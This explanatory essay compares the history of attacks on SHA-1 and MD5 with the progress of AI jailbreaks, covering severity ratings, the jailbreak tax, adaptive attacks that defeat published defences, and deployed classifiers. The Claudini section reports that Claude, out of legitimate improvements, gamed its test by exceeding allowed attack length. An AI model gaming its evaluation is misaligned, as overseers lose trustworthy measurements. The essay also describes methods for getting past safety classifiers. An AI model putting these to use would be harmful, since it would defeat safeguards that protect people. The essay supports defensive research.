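# "Attacks Only Get Better": A Saying from Cryptography Applied to AI Jailbreaks

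## The saying, and what happened to SHA-1 and MD5

"Attacks always get better; they never get worse" is a saying among cryptographers, often shortened to "attacks only get better". It warns that once someone finds a weakness in a cipher, others will study it and make it easier to exploit, so people should replace the cipher before the weakness becomes practical to exploit. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, popularized the saying by repeating it over the years as SHA-1, then the most popular hash function, slowly failed.

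Developers of AI models now face a seemingly similar problem, as people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Whether the saying applies to jailbreaks depends on why it was true in cryptography, and the record of SHA-1 is detailed enough to find out why.

Schneier has varied both the wording of the saying and its attribution. In February 2005, his *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* introduced it as an "old saying inside the NSA", the US National Security Agency. Two of his 2009 posts used the same words without crediting the NSA. *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* called them "the great truism of cryptanalysis", and a few weeks later *Another New AES Attack* called them "the cryptographer's adage". *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (2013) credited the agency again but gave the saying as "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse." In October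 2015, *SHA-1 Freestart Collision* returned to the 2005 wording. Schneier cites no document and names no speaker in the three posts that credit the NSA, so the attribution rests on his report.

### Hash functions, collisions and work factor

SHA-1 and MD5 are hash functions, which are public procedures that turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length (160 bits for SHA-1). Software uses the fingerprint as a stand-in for the message. For instance, when someone signs a contract digitally, the software signs the contract's fingerprint.

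That shortcut is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. Schneier gave an example in the comments under his 2005 post. A cheat writes one order to buy 1,000 shares and another to sell 1,000 shares, then makes a huge number of copies of each, varying the blank characters at the end, until a "buy" copy and a "sell" copy have the same fingerprint. If the victim signs one, the signature is also valid on the other.

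Collisions always exist, because there are infinitely many messages and only 2^160 fingerprints. Security therefore depends on how hard they are to find. Cryptographers measure this with a work factor, the number of operations an attack needs, usually written as a power of two, so that adding one to the exponent doubles the work. They compare attacks with brute force, which means trying messages until two fingerprints match. For a collision in SHA-1, brute force takes about 2^80 operations. The exponent is half of 160 because any matching pair will do. 2^80 messages form roughly 2^159 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^160 of matching.

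A preimage attack is much harder. The attacker is given a fingerprint and has to find a message that matches it, which takes about 2^160 operations by brute force for SHA-1. Cryptographers call a hash function broken as soon as somebody describes a method for either task that takes fewer operations than brute force, even if nobody has the computing power to run it.

### MD5, the precedent

Ron Rivest, an American cryptographer, published MD5 in 1992. Its fingerprints are 128 bits long, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^64 operations. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, describes how MD5 was broken. In 1993, cryptanalysts found collisions in its compression function, the inner routine that processes a message block by block. These were not collisions in MD5 itself, and industry went on to deploy it widely. In the mid-2000s, a team led by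 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang produced collisions for the whole function.

In 2007 Stevens and other colleagues found a worse kind of collision, called a chosen-prefix collision. In an ordinary collision, the attacker has little control over what the two messages contain. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker chooses two different openings, such as the names on two certificates, and computes endings that make the fingerprints match. Researchers used the technique to forge a certification authority, a body whose signatures browsers use to tell real websites from fakes. This in principle undermined the security of every encrypted website. Wong's *complexities of attacks on MD5 and SHA-1* later listed 2^39 operations for a chosen-prefix collision in MD5 and 2^16, or 65,536, for an ordinary one.

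### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2020

The NSA published SHA-1 in 1995 to repair a weakness in its own 1993 design, and refused to say what the weakness was. In February 2005 word spread that Wang and two colleagues could find collisions in about 2^69 operations. Brute force takes about 2^80 operations, which is 2^11 (2,048) times as many, so Schneier described the attack as "about 2,000 times faster".

The attack was still very expensive. Schneier started from a 1999 machine that had cost $250,000 and could perform 2^56 operations of an older cipher in 56 hours. He estimated that a similar machine built in 2005 would need three and a quarter years to perform 2^69 operations, and that one able to finish in 56 hours would cost $25 million to $38 million. He advised people to start moving to other hash functions without panic, and quoted Jon Callas, then chief technology officer of the encryption company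 PGP: "It's time to walk, but not run, to the fire exits."

In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin explain how the attack came to need less computation. SHA-1 scrambles each block of a message in 80 steps. The attacker takes two messages that differ in a few selected bits and needs the differences to cancel out by the end. In the early steps, the attacker can control the differences by choosing the message. The later steps depend on chance, so the work required is essentially the number of pairs the attacker must try before one succeeds. Earlier attackers had used a simplified model of how differences spread, which led to impossible conditions in the first steps. Wang's team found a way to shape the differences freely through the first 10 to 15 steps, which let them choose the pattern for the remaining steps that needed the fewest tries. Many later refinements were ways to get several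 good pairs for the work of finding one.

| Year | Result | Operations | Run in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Brute-force collision | 2^80 | No |
| 2005 | First collision attack on full SHA-1 | 2^69 | No |
| By 2009 | Improved version | 2^63 | No |
| 2013 | Stevens's attack | 2^61 | Not at the time |
| 2015 | "Freestart" collision, inner routine only | 2^57.5 | Yes |
| 2017 | First real collision | 2^63 | Yes |
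| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | Yes |

The 2017 figure is higher than the 2013 figure, but the attack had not got worse. Graphics cards need more operations than ordinary processors for this kind of search, but each operation costs far less money. By Leurent and Peyrin's conversion, the 2^61 operations Stevens's attack needs on ordinary processors correspond to 2^64.7 on a graphics card.

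The 2015 freestart collision in SHA-1 repeated MD5's early history. A hash function starts from a fixed value. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin let themselves choose that value, which a real attacker can't do, and found a collision in ten days on 64 graphics cards. Nobody knows a general way to turn such a result into a real collision, but it invalidated the mathematical argument that SHA-1 is safe because its inner routine is safe. The team also used the speeds it measured to estimate that a real collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. An industry body for web certificates was about to vote on allowing SHA-1 certificates for another year. The researchers advised against the extension, and the sponsors withdrew the ballot.

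The actual SHA-1 collision came in February 2017. Google (2017) reported that it took 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 (2^63) SHA-1 computations, using 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-card time. Schneier (2017) wrote in *SHA-1 Collision Found* that this was "not a surprise".

In 2013, the best chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1 took 2^77.1 operations. Leurent and Peyrin later cut this to 2^63.4 and ran the attack for two months on 900 rented graphics cards. They paid $75,000 and estimated that $45,000 would have been enough at lower rental prices. They used the result to make two encryption keys, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's, so that a third party's signature vouching for the attacker's key was also valid for the key in the victim's name. They also cut the cost of an ordinary collision to about $11,000.

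### Why attacks improve

In the 2015 post, Schneier called the saying "obviously true" and gave three reasons. Computers get faster, which speeds up every existing attack. People keep making small improvements to known attacks. And occasionally somebody invents a new kind of attack. He considered the growth of computing power generally predictable, the small improvements somewhat predictable, and the new attacks "not at all predictable".

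The SHA-1 figures show roughly how much better methods and faster hardware each contributed. Better methods cut the work from 2^80 for brute force to 2^63 for Google's computation, a factor of about 131,000. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, the rule of thumb behind Schneier's estimates, it became 256 times faster between 2005 and 2017. Together they made a collision about 33 million times easier to compute, and faster hardware alone would not have been nearly enough to match Google's result in 2017.

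The 2005 attack accounted for eleven of the 17 powers of two. Refinements over the next twelve years added only six, fewer than the eight that hardware would have added at that pace. Nobody could have predicted when the largest step would come. Even Schneier, who had been urging a move away from SHA-1 since 2004, wrote that he had expected a break "but not nearly this quickly and not nearly this impressively".

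Forecasts based on hardware trends were reasonably accurate about dates but less so about prices. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel extrapolated the cost of Stevens's attack, assuming ordinary processors and a doubling of computing power every 18 months. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "SHA-1"*, reprints the calculation: $2.77 million in 2012, about $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. Walker concluded that a crime syndicate could afford a collision by 2018. Schneier later judged the estimate "pretty accurate", which was true of the date, but the actual prices were lower. The freestart team's price for 2015 was between a sixth and a ninth of Walker's, mostly because they used graphics cards, and Leurent and Peyrin's $11,000 in 2020 was about a quarter of his 2021 figure. Walker had warned that other hardware and better cryptanalysis would push the cost below his estimates.

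### No speed, and no guarantee of a break

The saying doesn't indicate how fast an attack will improve, and Schneier himself misjudged this in 2009. That June, three cryptographers in Australia announced a collision attack on SHA-1 needing only 2^52 operations, 2,048 times fewer than the best figure at the time. Schneier wrote that, if their analysis was correct, a collision should follow "within the year". However, *Differential Path for SHA-1 with complexity* (McDonald, Hawkes and Pieprzyk, 2009) relied on another researcher's mistaken estimate of the work required, and the three withdrew it in August after discovering the error. The first collision came in February 2017, seven years and eight months after Schneier's post.

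There had been a hint that progress was slower than the headlines suggested. On the day of that post, Finney (2009) pointed out in *SHA-1 in 2**52* that a public project to find a collision had suspended its search in May "due to lack of progress". The project had been pooling volunteers' computers since 2007.

The withdrawn paper also helps clarify the sense in which attacks "never get worse". SHA-1's definition has not changed since 1995, and every published attack on it remains available. The best attack is the one that requires the least computation, so publishing another can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. For a fixed public target, the saying is therefore true almost by definition, unless a published attack turns out to be mistaken and is withdrawn. Defenders can, however, change the target, and they moved to SHA-2 and SHA-3. The mathematics favored them, as it does with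 encryption keys, where Schneier (2026) notes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that one extra bit adds very little work for the defender and doubles the attacker's work.

An attack can also improve for decades without ever breaking its target in practice. In July 2009, researchers who had developed an attack on AES-256, a version of the most widely used cipher, expected to reduce the number of operations it required from 2^119 to about 2^110.5. In *New Attack on AES*, Schneier (2009) repeated the saying but also gave his opinion that the attack "is, and probably forever will be, theoretical".

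Preimage attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 have improved but remain theoretical. The first theoretical preimage attack on MD5 appeared in 2009, and by 2012 such an attack took about 2^121 operations, compared with 2^128 for brute force, a reduction of no practical use. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier attacks.

Cryptanalysts measure progress against SHA-1 by how many of its 80 steps an attack can handle. Knellwolf and Khovratovich's *New Preimage Attacks against Reduced SHA-1* raised the record from 48 steps to 57 in 2012. It also reduced the 48-step attack from about 2^159 operations to about 2^151, which is still far too many to carry out. By 2015, according to the slides for *Practical Free-Start Collision Attacks on 76-step SHA-1*, theoretical attacks had reached 62 steps and practical ones about 30, with none on the full function.

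Practical progress has been slower still. Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256*, used automated logic solvers to attack the inner routines and reached 29 of MD5's 64 steps and 24 of SHA-1's 80. Each result is one step beyond the previous record for such solvers, which had stood since 2012. In practice, nobody can compute preimages for either full function, even though MD5 collisions take very little computation to find.

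Newer designs have held up better against collisions too. The day after Google's announcement, Electric Coin Co., the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, noted that no prominent secure hash function designed since about 2000 had been broken by a collision attack. It suggested that designers might have learned how to build secure ones. Zaikin still describes SHA-256, which dates from 2001, as resistant to both collisions and preimages.

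### A new attack in November 2026

AI models are now finding new attacks on cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither affected systems in use. A more prominent result followed on 30 November. Otto writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that the company found it with unreleased Claude models.

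The target this time was lattice cryptography, which rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks so far ignore this structure. The new quantum algorithm exploits it, and is far faster than any previously known method for extremely large lattices of a certain kind.

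The standards use small ones. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than older attacks that are themselves far out of reach. Even against the weakest settings, it would need well over 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic also reported no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, which the panel counted as evidence in favour of those lattices.

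The panel nevertheless thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and left open whether they would ever make the standards easier to break. Its advice, which resembles Schneier's in 2005, is to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level each application can support, and build systems whose owners can replace a scheme quickly.

### Terms for AI models

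Attacks on AI models target safeguards, which are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or banning accounts. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Developers also invite people to red-team their systems, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

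## What makes a jailbreak better, and what drives the improvement

Two collision attacks on SHA-1 are easy to compare because the better one needs fewer operations. Jailbreaks have no single measure like this, so anyone who claims they are improving has to say in what respect. One jailbreak might work almost every time but only for one narrow request, while another fails on most attempts but unblocks a whole class of requests. A third might get past the model's refusal but produce a useless answer.

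Researchers most often report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help with chemical weapons. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a success if any of up to 25 attempts works. If each attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance, 25 attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but the same safeguards can look strong or weak depending on the definition.

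### Rating severity

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way to combine several measures into one rating. It had just suspended its Claude Fable 5 model because of a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, and the industry had no agreed standard for judging how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set out four criteria for jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks:

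- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

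The success rate counts towards ease of weaponization and capability gain instead of being a separate criterion. A lower rate makes a jailbreak harder to weaponize because it takes more retries, and it reduces the capability gain if an expert has to pick out the answers that work.

In a fuller draft, Anthropic turned the criteria into a scale from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak 0, however broad or well known it is.

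Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, would have been serious. One that did so today would rate 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

On this scale, an attack can get worse, because a jailbreak's severity can fall when other tools catch up, even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Its severity can also rise overnight if somebody publishes the technique. Cryptanalysts measure attacks differently. The number of operations needed for a SHA-1 collision, for example, doesn't depend on what other tools attackers have.

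The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own framework in November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the framework resembles CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three.

A shared scale still leaves open who applies it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to update the safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has experience of such disputes but also an interest in them.

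### The jailbreak tax

To judge capability gain, an assessor needs to know how good the jailbroken model's answers are, which is hard to measure for harmful requests. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outside researchers rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. In another version, they reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, so that a model's existing safeguards would refuse them. They called the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

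jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's score before it was trained to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't increase the jailbreak tax.

The team tried eight attacks, and the loss of accuracy varied widely. Attacks that used a second AI model to keep rewriting the request reduced accuracy the most, by up to 92% in mathematics. Showing the model many examples of the forbidden kind of answer reduced accuracy very little. There was no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. On the reworded problems, two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaking reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%.

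The tax is lower on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from greater capability: the largest of their three Llama models had about as large a jailbreak tax as the smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study disguise the request in a cipher, and more capable models are better at decoding ciphers. By contrast, an attack that rewrites the request may change the question, and even a more capable model can't recover the lost information.

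The later result also means that a jailbreak can become more useful without anyone improving it. If an old cipher still gets past a newer model's safeguards, the attacker will usually get better answers than the older model gave. SHA-1 attacks had no equivalent, because a collision is equally valid however the attacker finds it.

Some of the tax remains on harder tasks. Averaged across all models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The researchers still advise developers not to rely on the tax as a safeguard, because the strongest attack tested barely reduced performance.

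### Cheaper search and more capable attackers

Schneier gave three reasons why attacks on ciphers improve: faster computers, small refinements to known attacks, and occasional new attacks. All three have counterparts in jailbreaking.

In much jailbreaking, a person or a program tries variations until one works, so cheaper computing allows more attempts. Panfilov and colleagues summarize earlier measurements showing that success rises with the number of attempts along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the attempts has a similar proportional effect. Success also rises with the computing power used to generate attacks. Defenders benefit from computing power too, since models that reason for longer before answering are harder to jailbreak. However, in a study of models trained to resist attacks, Howe and colleagues concluded that extra computing power helped the attacker more than the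 defender.

The attacker's ability matters too. Panfilov and colleagues studied this by having AI models attack one another, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers. They removed the refusal training from 22 attacker models and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 50 harmful requests for each pair. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

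An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Success declined slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology predicted their success better than those in science and mathematics, which makes sense for attacks that work largely by persuasion.

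This supports the saying for a model that stays in service unchanged, because attackers will have better models to use against it every year. But an attacker whose ability stays the same finds each new generation of targets harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues expect this to happen to human red-teamers, though their forecast represents human ability by a single test score, which is a crude measure of skill at manipulating a model.

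Greater capability does not guarantee resistance either. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. The researchers left them out when fitting the curve and took them as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer. Drawing on tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies credited the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards.

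### Refining known attacks

The strongest evidence for refinement is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It examined 12 recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Developers typically test such defences against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general search programs that ignore how the defence works. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, tailored to each defence, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

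| Kind of defence | How it works | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that keep the model to its task or steer it away from harm | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | 95% for one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for the other |

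Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defences, compared with more than 95% for adaptive attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, one of the training defences, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% with adaptive attacks.

Knowing the defence's design helped but wasn't essential. Against MELON, which relies on a hidden check, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how the check worked, and 95% with full knowledge of the design.

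Nasr and colleagues succeeded with a familiar kind of attack. Their programs repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results and used the best ones to propose more. The researchers tuned this cycle to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the subset of cases used to compare the two approaches, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

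The same thing had already happened with image classifiers, AI systems that identify what a picture shows. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, according to Nasr and colleagues, who cite studies from 2018 and 2020 as examples.

The 2025 results come from tests of whether each defence could be broken with generous resources. The researchers did not look for the least effort needed to break it, so their success rates are no substitute for a work factor. A defence that fails after a week of expert effort might still stop most attackers.

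Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The methods used in the two kinds of attack overlap. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, but two defences are a small sample.

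### New attacks, and agents that devise them

One family of jailbreaks has developed much as the attacks on SHA-1 did. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, a program that uses a model's internal calculations to search for text that will make the model comply. Finding one short piece of text took 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512), according to Nasr and colleagues. Other researchers have since refined GCG into more than 30 variants.

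AI agents can now refine jailbreak methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of over 30 earlier methods, along with a program for testing new ones within a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code, tested it and used the results to plan the next version.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method got 48% of a set of harmful requests past it, and the best agent-devised method got 80%. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the agents hadn't seen them while developing the method.

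In a second experiment, the agents developed methods on unrelated models, with the artificial goal of making each model produce random text. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against a version of MetaSecAlign. The best ones succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning. The agents had therefore found better general ways to search, rather than a trick that worked on one model.

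Most of the progress came from combining parts of earlier methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had stalled, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Agents did much worse without the library of earlier work. In one run, after running out of legitimate improvements, Claude began gaming the test, for example by using longer attack text than the rules allowed. This improved its score during development but didn't help against new requests.

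*Claudini* therefore shows AI speeding up refinement, the second of Schneier's reasons, more than the third. But the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their set-up made agents run a complete attack to test each idea. The lattice attack that Claude models found in November 2026 lends that view some support because it exploited structure that the best practical attacks had ignored. AI-devised jailbreaks may not remain recombinations.

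### Research prototypes and deployed systems

Many of these attacks broke research prototypes, or models without the extra protection that large developers put around their products, so their success may reveal little about stronger defences. This limitation applies to much of the evidence from *The Attacker Moves Second*. One exception is Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. Adaptive attacks got past it more than 90% of the time, but in a test of prompt injection rather than jailbreaking.

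*Claudini* is limited in a different way, because its agents' methods require access to the target's internal calculations, which outsiders have for open-weight models but not for closed ones such as Claude. Its attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard is still relevant to real systems, since that model has been released and companies can use it. The experiment by Panfilov and colleagues did include closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it measured only persuasion by other AI models.

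The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested 28 jailbreaks against the company's deployed classifiers. They used 25 harmful biology requests and counted how many exchanges the classifiers failed to block. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third.

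Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that needs no access to the model's internals, did much better. It evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time across three Claude models, with less than 5% loss of accuracy. The researchers also found that versions of this attack that were better at evading the classifier reduced accuracy no more than weaker versions did, although defenders had hoped that stronger attacks would reduce it more.

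Deployed safeguards stop most known jailbreaks, including many that skilled red-teamers designed to beat them, but a single good attack can be enough to defeat them. Safeguards also vary widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that when FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, two held and the other two were each broken for under $300.

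## Whether safeguards improve as well

The saying is only about attacks. Developers keep changing their safeguards, so a new model can be harder to jailbreak than the last one even if jailbreaks have improved. The best evidence comes from teams that attack deployed models and record how much effort a jailbreak takes.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of testing. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. They found one for every system they tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

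Some systems took far more work to break than others. The institute compared two unnamed models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new technique. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

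This comparison covers a single pair of models, and Davies, whose team ran the tests, calls time "a pretty rough metric". Much of the difference depends on whether a public technique happened to work. Some of it may depend on who made each model, which the institute doesn't disclose. Davies reported that the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

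Davies attributes the gains more to investment than to smarter models, based partly on a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. In that competition, models' resistance to attack correlated only weakly with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (R² = 0.097).

A weak correlation makes capability an unlikely main cause, but doesn't prove that investment is the cause. A comparison within a single model is more persuasive. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the extra safeguards its developer had added for biology. Biological misuse may also be easier to block, since the institute notes that developers can restrict a subject more freely when it has fewer harmless uses.

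### Constitutional Classifiers

The institute links the progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company builds them. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers of each kind. The developers translate and reword these examples and add known jailbreak techniques.

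The developers use the examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, they can edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and by its count 183 took an active part. Over two months they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, although participants extracted some harmful information.

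The prototype refused too readily for everyday use, so the team trained a less strict version. In automated tests, a model with the new classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. The new classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, which was stricter than the version with these modest increases.

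Anthropic's red-teamers later found ways to hide harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that checks the two together. This took 50% more computing power, so they added a less demanding first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing power.

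| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal check first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

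A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The rate at which testers found them fell from 0.019 per thousand attempts for the first system to 0.005 for the last, but the last figure is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7, and if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed. The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in security.

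Four attacks on the first system got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the second system did the same after 100 hours. Paid participants found no such attack on the third system, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

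Human testing is a weak guide to what automated attacks can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in early 2026 an automated attack got past Constitutional Classifiers that human red-teamers had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans.

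Without that exemption, an account that kept triggering the classifiers would probably lose access. The institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a system that judges each exchange separately can miss an attack spread over many of them. It also recommends layering defences so that protection doesn't depend on any single one. Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific countermeasures after the institute shared its results.

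### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The UK institute left its two models unnamed, but FAR.AI published a comparison of named ones. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team ran the attacks in June and July 2026 against the flagship models of four developers.

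The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The team ran an attack on all 72 requests in an area only if it passed two short trials, and counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them. AI graders decided whether each answer was harmful enough to count as a jailbreak. Compared with human judgements, they missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures, so the totals are more likely too low than too high.

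| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

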